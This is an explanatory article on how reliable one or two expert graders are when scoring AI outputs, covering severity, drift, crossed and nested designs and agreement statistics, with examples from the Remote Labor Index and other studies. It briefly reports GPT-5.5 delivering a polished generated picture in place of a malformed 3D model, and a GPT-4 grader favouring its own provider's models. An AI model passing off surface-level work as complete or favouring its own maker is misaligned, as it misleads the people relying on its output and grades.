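# Grading AI outputs with one or two experts: reliability, calibration and remedies

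## What it means for one or two experts to grade AI outputs

In expert grading, a specialist measures what an AI system can do by reading, watching or running its output and giving it a score or verdict. Evaluators use this method when no program can check the answer, as with a legal memo, a floor plan or an animated advertisement. The person who assigns the score is called the grader, or "rater" in statistics, though a language model can also do the grading. In many evaluations, only one or two graders see each output, and often the same specialist also wrote the task and decided what would count as a good answer.

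Suppose a patent attorney writes ten tasks based on her own practice, gives each to two AI models, and marks the twenty answers pass or fail. The first model passes seven tasks and the second passes five. These scores may reflect the quality of the answers, but they could also reflect her preference for short memos, standards that loosened over the afternoon, or a couple of borderline answers she would have marked differently on another day. No one can tell from these marks which explanations are right, because she was the only grader and marked each answer once.

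Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, did something close to this in February 2026 with tasks from his own job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, his test was whether he would want to use the final product in practice. One task was to analyse some data and write a publishable article about the results. Ho found that the draft by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface but had stylistic and factual problems, and he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The models failed all of his tasks. Ho is the best judge of whether he would use a draft, but his verdicts alone cannot show whether a colleague would have applied the same standard.

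Epoch has since widened the exercise to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders now use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels for each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. It still counts this as failure, because Epoch would reject or send back work of that standard from an employee. A later round with newer models ended the same way (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch also acts on its grades. It dropped the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

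### Three ways to arrange the grading

The patent attorney who marks her own ten tasks is using the cheapest arrangement. She knows what a good answer needs, and she holds both models to the same standard, so if she is harsh, she is harsh to both. But each answer gets only one mark. She could check her consistency by marking some answers again later, but that wouldn't show whether another patent attorney would agree with her.

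A larger project may split the outputs among several experts, for example by giving four attorneys five answers each. This is faster, and each attorney can grade the answers closest to their specialty. Each answer still gets only one grade, though readers can easily mistake the four attorneys for a panel because all their names appear on the study. If one attorney is unusually strict, the answers they grade will look worse than they are. If those happen to include more answers from one model than from the others, that model will score unfairly low by comparison.

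In double grading, a second grader scores each output without seeing the first grade. Two attorneys who both mark all twenty answers produce forty marks, and the two marks on each answer can be compared. This takes twice the expert time and, unlike the other arrangements, requires a rule for turning differing grades into one verdict, such as when one attorney passes an answer and the other fails it. This rule, called adjudication, may be a discussion, an average, a third grader or a majority vote, and the choice can change the final score.

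### The terms for what can go wrong

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently independent graders give the same outputs the same grades. If the two attorneys give the same verdict on seventeen of the twenty answers, they agree on 85% of them. Self-consistency is how consistently one grader gives the same output the same grade on different occasions. A grader who fails a memo in March, forgets it, and passes the identical memo in April has little self-consistency.

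Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other graders would, as when an examiner gives six wherever colleagues give seven. Drift is a change in a grader's standard during the work. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports entered in a three-day AI safety contest, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way. These reports were not AI outputs, but a grader working through a pile of model answers faces the same problem. When two models are being compared, drift can do more damage than severity, because constant severity lowers both models' marks while a falling standard favours the model whose answers the grader read last.

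A grade is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A memo's grade is not valid if it rises with the number of cases cited, whether or not they support the argument. The other four properties don't guarantee validity. A grader can be consistent, free of drift, no stricter than anyone else and in full agreement with a colleague while both of them grade the wrong quality.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. One job in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI systems on real freelance jobs, called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows this by placing the actual 3D model, untextured and malformed, beside the picture. If two graders looked at the picture, never opened the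 3D file and passed the work, they would agree perfectly and both be wrong. A third grader who opened the file and failed the work would look unreliable in the statistics. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that graders who agree may have converged on surface features that are only loosely related to quality.

### Why there are so few graders

Expert time is expensive. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues had practising attorneys judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, and valued their time at about $48,500, or about $1,600 a task. This value is imputed, since much of the work was unpaid. It assumes $1,000 an hour for attorneys from the partner law firms and $125 an hour for those who came through the data company Snorkel AI. If the patent attorney spends twenty minutes on each of her twenty answers, the grading takes nearly seven hours and is worth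 about $6,700 at the higher rate. A second grader doubles that.

Even a study with many graders can rely on one expert at some stage. Yang and colleagues needed drafts of deliberately different quality, and a single attorney with more than 30 years in transactional law reviewed the methods for producing them and decided which gave a realistic spread.

Money matters more because experts aren't interchangeable. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including jewellery design, architecture and audio production. Being able to tell whether a ring's prongs look professional doesn't qualify someone to grade a music transcription. Having two matched specialists grade each project would take 23 pairs, each judging about ten projects. That assumes one pair can cover a whole category, but most categories contain several distinct kinds of work. The audio category, for instance,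 includes music composition, which differs a good deal from the rest of it.

### The Remote Labor Index

The headline number of the Remote Labor Index comes entirely from human verdicts and has changed a lot in a year. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built the index at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They gathered most of the projects from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken its professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

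The grader reads the brief, studies the professional's work and then opens the AI's. The grader chooses one of three verdicts and justifies it in writing: the AI's work falls short and a reasonable client would not accept it, it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, or it does that and is better overall. The automation rate, the figure people quote, is the share of projects that receive either of the last two verdicts.

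Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project but abandoned the approach. A design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, so the rubrics lacked validity. The researchers replaced them with the single question about a reasonable client, and graders are also told to set their own taste aside. Graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, and are not to penalize the AI for a minor defect if the professional's work has a similar one.

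The paper is slightly unclear about how many people judge each project. The main text describes three independent graders and a majority vote, but an appendix gives the number as two to three. That range would fit a procedure in which a third grader comes in only when the first two disagree, which the appendix describes for a companion exercise where graders compare the work of two AI systems.

Graders agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate, helped by calibration and by the poor quality of AI work in 2025. To bring graders to a common standard, the researchers revised the instructions and audited the graders until agreement on a random subset reached at least 85%. The final instructions produced the 94.4%. More than a third of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and about one in six involved corrupted files. Graders could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and they needed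 11.4 minutes on average. When asked which of two AI deliverables was better, graders agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three options. They made opposite choices 5.9% of the time. The material was much the same in both exercises, so a good part of the 94.4% came from the question asked and from failures that were easy to spot, and the figure is not a fixed property of the graders.

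The researchers also audited every verdict that rated the AI's work as good as the professional's or better. To check for mistakes in the other direction, two of the paper's authors regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none in which a grader had wrongly failed the AI, so the true rate of such errors is probably below 5.8%. This check is sensible, but it again depends on the judgement of two people.

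The scores have since risen steeply. The 2025 figures below come from Mazeika and colleagues, the mid-2026 figures from the Center for AI Safety, and the November 2026 figures from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts were calculated from the percentages and the total of 240 projects.

| Date | AI system | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
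| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |

The rise from six projects to 99 is far too large for a few careless verdicts to explain. Better models account for only part of it, because by mid-2026 the evaluators were also giving each system up to 24 hours, a larger budget and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts.

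Grading has become more demanding. When the leading model had six successes, one wrong pass would have added a sixth to its score, but the researchers could recheck every pass, which they say was possible because there were so few. One model now has ninety-nine passes, which would take much longer to recheck. The failures are also harder to judge, since graders need little expertise to reject corrupted files and eight-second videos but may need an architect to assess a nearly professional floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between graders to fall for this reason, and suggested using more experienced graders and allowing more time per project.

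The newer scores came without a new figure for grader agreement. Scale Labs, the Scale AI group that runs the human grading, was still quoting the 94.4% agreement from launch on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, when the top score there had reached 15.8%. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. Anthropic's table lists the 41.3% score without naming the graders. The rise in scores is almost certainly real, but it is not known how closely two graders would now agree on the borderline projects, which decide whether a model scores 35% or 45%.

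### Four views of what to do

Evaluators who can afford only one or two experts can choose from four broad kinds of advice. The first is to have a second expert independently grade a sample of the outputs and to publish how often the two agree, so that readers can judge how far to trust the other grades. The second is to keep a single expert but change the question, for example by asking which of two outputs is better (comparative judgement) instead of asking for a score. That change worked well for the attorneys in *JudgmentBench*. The third is to preserve disagreement between competent experts, on the view that it often reveals something about the work itself, which is lost if the evaluator averages the grades or trains the graders to agree. The fourth is to have experts do much less of the grading, either by setting the reference answers in advance (an answer key) or by using a language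 model to score the outputs (a machine grader).

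## Why a strict grader and a hard task look the same

A grade depends on the model's quality, the task's difficulty and the grader's severity. The simplest way to write this is as a sum, with a remainder for everything else:

grade = quality − difficulty − severity + remainder

Suppose a model would score 80 on an average legal task with an average grader. If the task is 10 points harder than average and the attorney grading it is 5 points stricter than average, the expected grade is 65. If she gives 68, the remainder is 3. Some of that is luck, such as an unusually good answer or a generous mood. Some comes from a particular combination, as when the task falls in an area of patent law that the model knows very well.

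Models of this kind come from educational testing, and researchers now apply them to AI. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a version called the many-facet Rasch model to study language models that grade social media comments for hatefulness. This version adds a threshold for each step on the rating scale, and its sum gives the log-odds of a rating instead of the rating itself. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so a strict grader can't take 30 points off a model that scores 20, but log-odds have no such limits. The examples below use plain points because points are easier to follow.

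### When experts grade only their own tasks

Suppose expert A writes and grades a hundred tasks, expert B does the same in another field, and one model attempts them all. A passes 70% of the answers and B passes 40%. B's tasks may be harder, or B may be a stricter grader. The model may also be weak in B's field, which here counts as B's tasks being harder.

Luck would be a further explanation if each expert had written only ten tasks. Two sets of ten with the same true pass rate of 55% would still differ by three or more passes about one time in four. With a hundred tasks each, luck can't plausibly account for 30 points, but the other explanations remain. Here are four versions of them, treating percentage points as if they simply added up:

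| Explanation | How much harder B's tasks are | How much stricter B is | Pass rate if A graded B's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's tasks are harder | 30 points | 0 | 40% |
| B is stricter | 0 | 30 points | 70% |
| Some of each | 15 points | 15 points | 55% |
| B's tasks are easier, but B is much stricter | −10 points | 40 points | 80% |

All four predict exactly the pass rates that A and B reported. B grades only B's tasks, and no one else grades them, so each of those grades reflects B's severity and the task's difficulty added together. If you add ten points to B's severity and subtract ten points from the difficulty of each of B's tasks, no expected grade changes. No analysis of these grades can therefore separate the two, however many tasks the experts write. The last column contains the missing information. To get it, A would have to grade some of the answers to B's tasks, which is the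 idea behind a linking set.

*Subset reconnection*, a page in the manual for Winsteps, a program that fits such models, gives an example with two pairs of judges rating creativity. One pair rates Anne, Betty and Chris, and the other rates David, Edward, Fred and George. Betty has the highest average in her group, 6.3 on a scale that goes up to 9, and George has the highest in his, 5.3. Nothing in the data rules out that Betty's judges were a little over one point more generous than George's, in which case George would be the more creative of the two. Comparisons within a group are still possible. Cavendish and Davey both rated George's group, and Cavendish gave 1.15 points more on average, so Davey is stricter.

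To get a single answer, you have to add an assumption. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes the usual ones. If you assume that the tasks are equally difficult, B is 30 points stricter than A. You get the same result if an organiser allocated tasks to graders at random and you assume that the two sets are equally difficult on average. If you instead assume that the experts are equally strict, the whole difference comes from task difficulty.

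If tasks were really allocated to experts at random, it is reasonable to assume that each expert's tasks are equally hard on average. That assumption is hard to defend when experts write their own tasks, because a patent attorney and an architect write about different kinds of work, and one of them may have set out to write tasks that models fail. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* discusses a similar problem with exam candidates who choose their own essay question. Weaker candidates may write about a day at the zoo and stronger ones about relativity, so the two groups can't be assumed to be equally able. The suggested remedy is to have subject experts read essays on both questions and match those that show the same ability. This can work, but it requires new judgements from people who have seen both sets.

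### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every grader grades every output, while in a nested design, each grader has outputs that nobody else grades. The choice matters most for comparing models.

Suppose two models have true quality 60 and 70, and one of two experts takes 15 points off everything. The other expert grades accurately.

| Who grades what | Weaker model (60) | Better model (70) | Better model's lead |
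|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts grade both models, and their grades are averaged | 52.5 | 62.5 | 10 |
| The strict expert grades both models | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| The strict expert grades only the better model | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| The strict expert grades only the weaker model | 45 | 70 | 25 |

When both experts grade both models, each model's score is 7.5 points too low, but the gap between the models is right. The gap is also right when the strict expert grades both models alone, so a second grader isn't needed to cancel severity. When each model has its own grader, the order may reverse or the gap may more than double. Assigning graders by coin toss would give the right gap on average over many studies, but the gap in each study would still be wrong by 15 points.

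Task difficulty cancels out of the comparison between models in the same way. If A grades both models on A's tasks and B grades both models on B's tasks, hard tasks or strict grading lower both models' scores from a given expert by the same amount. So A and B can establish which model is better even though they will never know why their pass rates differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, similarly notes that a judge who habitually uses the high end of the scale distorts the level of the scores but not the ranking.

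Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how the way outputs are assigned to graders affects the stability of rankings. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated text from professional translators, with three translators rating each text. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and counted how often a repeat study preserved the direction of every significant difference between translation systems. For English–German, this happened about twice as often when one translator graded every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned without any rule. Giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system also helped a lot, but generally less. A translator may be strict about one kind of text and relaxed about another, and only having the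 same translator grade every version of a document removes that difference. Riley and colleagues looked only at rankings, so their result doesn't show that the scores themselves were at the right level.

A crossed design is especially valuable when a study is looking for a small effect. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four experts scored every product proposal from 148 teams, which had access to a language model at different stages of the work. The main finding was that teams scored only 0.36 points higher if they had the language model while gathering ideas than if they had it while choosing among them. Because all four experts scored every team, their severities cancel out and cannot explain this difference. If one expert had scored the first group and another the second, a 0.36-point difference in severity would have been enough to hide the effect or to create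 it where none existed.

Medical schools often can't avoid nesting because they run practical exams in parallel, with different examiners for each group of students. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* describes the resulting scores as unlinked. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* reports that groups of examiners differed by as much as 1.3 standard deviations, enough to change the result for up to 16% of students. The researchers could measure this because examiners also scored videos of student performances.

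Many datasets fall somewhere between crossed and nested. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, which should protect the ranking from differences in severity. The ranking still shifted when the ratings were adjusted for severity. Severity probably doesn't explain the whole shift, because a model with no rater terms also swapped two of the systems. Fitting the adjustment separately for each system may have moved some of the others.

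### When the gap is wrong too

The gap between the models' scores is reliable only if the grader treats both models alike. A grader who likes short answers may give the weaker model in the example 12 extra points for brevity, putting it ahead of the better model by 72 to 70. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles this by adding a separate term for each pairing of grader and model, on top of the grader's general severity. The paper demonstrates this on simulated data in which several graders score the same models. With only one grader, grading more answers doesn't help, because every grade combines the grader's taste for the model with the model's quality, just as B's grades combined B's severity with the difficulty of B's tasks.

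*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated such favouritism in a machine grader. When GPT-4 chose between two answers, it favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to about 60%. The estimate is rough. The paper gives no confidence interval for it, and the overall correction moves the provider's models up, although removing favouritism alone should move them down.

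Pass marks can also distort the gap, even when the grader has no favourites. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 62.6 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. If the pass mark is 60, about 70% of the answers pass. A grader who is four points stricter would pass 39%. That four-point difference, which hardly anyone would notice in the scores, could explain the whole difference between A and B.

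Suppose a better model's answers average 70. The milder grader passes 98% of them and the stricter one 88%, so the better model leads by 28 percentage points with the milder grader and by 49 with the stricter one. With a grader 20 points stricter than the milder one, both models fail nearly everything and the lead almost disappears. The better model stays ahead, but the size of its lead depends mostly on where the pass mark falls.

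A grader's severity matters most when many answers are close to the pass mark. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* points out that differences between examiners may affect very few students in an exam that nearly everyone passes, but a significant minority when 30% fail. Likewise, a slightly stricter set of graders would probably change the top score on the Remote Labor Index by more points now than it would have when nearly every project failed.

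Gaps also shrink near the top of a scale. If two models deserve 92 and 99 and a generous grader adds ten points to each, both get the maximum of 100. In the ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied, most raters seldom used the lower end of the seven-point scale, and they often gave a 7 for factual accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been good, or the raters may not have been able to tell good from very good. Easy tasks have the same effect as generous graders. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, once a model can do nearly every task in a test, you can learn very little from its score about how good it is.

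### Which claims need a common standard

A claim needs a common standard if it would change when a stricter but equally competent expert did the grading.

| Claim | Needs a common standard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes 40% of legal tasks | Yes | A stricter attorney would report a lower figure |
| The model is better at law than at architecture | Yes | Different experts grade the two fields |
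| Models have improved since last year | Yes | The graders may have changed, or their standards may have drifted |
| Model X is better than model Y, with the same expert and tasks | No | Severity and difficulty cancel |
| The model does better with a search tool, with the same expert and tasks | No | Severity and difficulty cancel |

The claims marked "no" still depend on the expert having no favourites and staying equally strict from one model to the next. They also cover only which model is better, and a claim about how much better it is needs more care, especially if the grades are pass or fail.

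Many of the figures people quote need a common standard, and so do many practical uses of grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade student essays, lists placement, feedback, pass marks and tracking over time as uses in which a grader's severity affects whether students get fair treatment.

Comparisons over time are the easiest to fix. If last year's outputs still exist, this year's expert can grade a mixture of old and new ones. The Remote Labor Index reduces the problem by having graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, so a grader who dislikes a certain style of rendering will dislike it in both. But a strict grader will still reject more of the AI's work than a lenient one would.

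### A study with one person's ratings

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) acknowledges relying on a single grader. The study covers artificial survey answers, which a language model writes in words and which must then be converted to ratings from 1 to 5. Often the same model does both, and Vera Pichardo wanted to know whether this biases the rating. The alternative was an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. This method derived each rating from how close the answer was to sample statements for the five points on the scale.

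To test the methods, one researcher assigned the correct ratings for 69 human-written answers. The paper calls this reliance on one person's ratings its most significant limitation. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the researcher's rating 87% of the time, GPT-4o 83%, and the embedding method 65–67%. A different researcher's ratings would probably have produced different percentages. Before running any models, the researcher flagged about 14 of the 69 ratings as ones that a reasonable second person might change. The paper estimates from this that even an excellent method would match only 87–90% of the ratings. Claude's 87% is already within that range, so its remaining misses could be mistakes or reasonable differences of opinion.

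The comparisons are more secure, because every method was tested on the same answers and against the same reference ratings. Claude matched 60 of the 69 ratings and the embedding method matched 45. A second researcher would have to change at least eight ratings from Claude's to the embedding method's to reverse that order. Claude's lead over GPT-4o, which matched 57, is much less secure, since two such changes in GPT-4o's favor would reverse it.

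The main experiment depends even less on the researcher's standard. Claude wrote 345 new answers, each aimed at a target rating, and then rated them. Its ratings were 0.31 points lower on average than the embedding method's. That difference doesn't depend on the targets, because both methods rated the same texts. The variance of Claude's errors was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the embedding method. If every target were half a point too high, all the errors would shift by half a point and both variances would stay the same. GPT-4o's errors on the same texts had a variance of 0.23, so Claude's low variance can't be explained by its having rated its own writing.

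The experiment can't show which method is closer to the truth on average. Claude's ratings averaged 0.23 points below the targets, and the embedding method's averaged 0.08 points above them. But if the texts themselves fell about 0.3 points below their targets, Claude's average would be nearly right and the embedding method's would be about 0.4 points too high. Other people would have to rate the texts to check this.

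## What agreement statistics measure and where they mislead

When two people have graded the same outputs, evaluators usually summarize their agreement in one number. The choice of statistic matters because the same two attorneys can look nearly interchangeable by one measure and not much better than chance by another.

### The main measures

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which both graders gave the same grade. But graders sometimes agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people choosing labels at random will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is even more common when one label is rare. If two graders each pass 95% of outputs at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

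Most other measures therefore compare the observed agreement (Po) with the agreement expected by chance (Pe). In the formulas below, p is the average of the two graders' pass rates.

| Measure | Formula | Grades it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Po = matching grades ÷ all outputs | Any set of categories |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe), with Pe from each grader's own pass rate | Pass/fail or other unordered categories, two graders |
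| Weighted kappa | 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance) | Ordered levels, two graders |
| Krippendorff's alpha (α) | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) | Any type of grade, any number of graders |
| Gwet's AC1 | (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2p(1 − p) for pass/fail | Unordered categories, two or more graders (a version called AC2 handles ordered levels) |
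| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance between graders + leftover variance) | Numerical scores, two or more graders |

Cohen's kappa calculates Pe, the agreement expected by chance, from each rater's pass rate. If one attorney passes 55% of the answers and the other passes 50%, by chance they would both pass 27.5% and both fail 22.5%, so Pe is 50%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

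Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the grades, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 3 against a 4.

Alpha comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it by comparing the observed disagreement between graders with the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate the latter, the analyst pools all the grades and ignores who gave which. The analyst also chooses how to measure the distance between two grades, such as the squared difference for numerical scores. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of graders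 and any type of grade, even when some grades are missing.

### The kappa paradox

Suppose two graders each mark the same two sets of 100 outputs as pass or fail. One set is balanced, with about half the outputs passing, and the other is lopsided, with most passing.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 45 | 80 |
| Only the first grader passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second grader passes | 5 | 5 |
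| Both graders fail | 40 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement, as kappa defines it | 50% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The graders disagree about 15 outputs in each set, yet kappa is less than half as large in the lopsided set. The difference comes entirely from chance agreement. In the balanced set, the graders beat chance by 35 of a possible 50 percentage points, which gives a kappa of 0.70. In the lopsided set, two graders passing 90% and 85% of outputs at random would agree 78% of the time. The graders beat that by seven of a possible 22 points, which gives a kappa of 0.32.

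In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to the fact that kappa can be low even when graders agree often, which became known as the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that the cause is how kappa estimates chance agreement. If two graders each judge 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad outputs correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree 82% of the time, no matter how many of the outputs are good. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the outputs are good and only 0.25 if 95% are, even though they are equally accurate in both cases.

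A grader's fail verdicts become much less trustworthy as the share of good outputs rises. When half the outputs are good, one in ten of the grader's fails is a mistake. When 95% are good, about two in three of the same grader's fails are mistakes, because good outputs that could be wrongly failed far outnumber bad ones. Kappa falls partly because the verdicts contain less information about which outputs are bad.

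Unlike kappa, Gwet's AC1 assumes that graders know the right verdict for some outputs and guess the rest, and that only guesses can produce agreement by luck. No one can tell which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts split, as 4p(1 − p). A guess leads to agreement half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). In the lopsided set, p is 0.875, so the estimated share of guesses is 44% and chance agreement is 22%, far below kappa's 78%.

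AC1's weak point is that a lopsided split between passes and fails doesn't prove the graders knew what they were doing. Suppose one grader passes all 100 outputs without reading them and a careful colleague passes 95. AC1 is 0.95, which looks excellent, but kappa is exactly 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the chance agreement in AC1 can't exceed 0.5, even if some of the graders classify at random.

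*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used social media commentary to track harms from AI. Two people checked samples from each stage of its automated pipeline and judged most of them correct. Kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave the same verdict every time. The paper attributes this to the kappa paradox and cites high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. That may be right, but kappa is always zero when one grader never varies, however good that grader is. The grades can't show whether this person would have recognised an error.

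*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern, high percent agreement with low kappa, in one category when it compared language models acting as graders. It drew the opposite conclusion, that imbalance in the data produced the high agreement.

A full table of verdicts is more useful in such cases than another coefficient. In the lopsided set, the graders would report similar pass rates, 90% and 85%, so either could give a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. But they failed 20 different outputs between them and agreed on only five of those, so their grades may be unreliable for finding bad outputs. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. Agreement on fails is twice the number of outputs both graders failed, divided by the total number of fails they gave, which here is 10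 ÷ 25, or 40%. The same calculation for passes gives 91%.

Gwet's example of the paradox shows why the separate figures matter. Two raters classified 125 people and agreed on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, was −0.03. The raters gave seven negative verdicts between them but never both gave one to the same person. Gwet finds the low pi counterintuitive and expects such raters to be highly reliable, but their agreement was of no use if the negatives were the cases that mattered.

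The Remote Labor Index also had 94.4% agreement at launch, when passes were rare. With that level of agreement, two equally strict graders would have a kappa of −0.03 if they never passed the same project, but 0.44 if they agreed on passing 2.5% of projects. AC1 would be 0.94 in both cases, so readers couldn't use it to tell whether the graders ever agreed on a success. The researchers' audit of every passing verdict was therefore a much better safeguard than a high agreement figure.

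### Differences in severity

Krippendorff also objects that kappa can rise when graders apply different standards. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 outputs, with 30 joint passes and 30 joint fails. If their 40 disagreements split evenly, each grader passes 50 outputs and kappa is 0.20. If the first grader passes all 40 disputed outputs, the graders pass 70 and 30 outputs, and kappa rises to 0.31. The graders now differ much more in severity, but the gap between their pass rates lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same 60% agreement exceeds chance by more. Alpha stays at 0.20 because it uses the pooled pass rate, which is 50% in both cases.

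Correlation has a bigger blind spot. Suppose two attorneys score five memos out of ten:

| Memo | Attorney A | Attorney B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

The correlation between their scores is a perfect 1, although B scores every memo two points lower than A does. With a pass mark of 6, A passes four memos and B passes two. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, warns that correlation shows only association.

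The intraclass correlation (ICC) has two versions. The absolute-agreement version, given in the table of formulas, counts the gap between graders as error. The memos' scores have a variance of 2.5 within each attorney's column, and the two-point gap between the attorneys gives a grader variance of 2. There is no leftover variance, so the ICC is 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.56. The consistency version omits the grader variance and gives 1, as correlation does.

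The consistency version is enough when differences in severity between the attorneys cancel out, as they do if both grade every output and the only question is which model is better. Claims that depend on a common standard, such as a pass rate, need the absolute-agreement version.

### One grader or the average of several

An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of a single grader's scores or of the average over several graders. Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one grader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k graders:

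reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.50 and two graders, the reliability of the average score is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A third grader raises it to 0.75 and a fourth to 0.80, so each added grader helps less than the one before. The formula assumes that the graders are about equally good and make independent mistakes. Averaging can't remove a mistake that they share, such as never opening the bathroom's 3D file.

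*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) reports the reliability of several scales both for a single grader and for the average of multiple graders. The least reliable scale, which recorded how much general information about mental health a chatbot gave, had a reliability of 0.28 for one grader and 0.61 for the average of four. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 11 such graders.

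A project can mislead readers, even by accident, if it has three people grade a small sample, publishes the reliability of their average, and then lets one person grade everything else. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), paid contractors graded how relevant documents were to search queries, with at least three grades for each document. Alpha was 0.571 for individual grades, while the ICC for the panel's average was 0.802. The higher figure is fair for that study because it used the averages, but it would greatly overstate the reliability of grades from a single contractor.

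### Four graders and fifteen chatbots

Sterna and colleagues' main results show how much a single coefficient can obscure. They sent fifteen language models the same 30 daily messages from a fictional user sliding into psychosis. The user began with stress and questions about online privacy and ended by asking the chatbot to be his ally in exposing a conspiracy. Claude Opus 4.1 ended its conversation after the last message without replying, so there were 449 replies in total.

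Four trained psychology students rated all 449 replies. Their main scale measured how far the model recognised signs of a mental health problem. A reply scored 1 if it treated the user's worries as ordinary questions about technology, and 4 if it consistently treated them as signs of such a problem.

Alpha on this scale was 0.761. The ICC was 0.820 for a single grader and 0.948 for the average of four, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. One grader differed from the other three, although these figures suggest that all four were fairly similar. That grader's mean score was 2.47, while the others' means ranged from 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa between this grader and each of the others was 0.68–0.70, compared with 0.91–0.95 among the other three.

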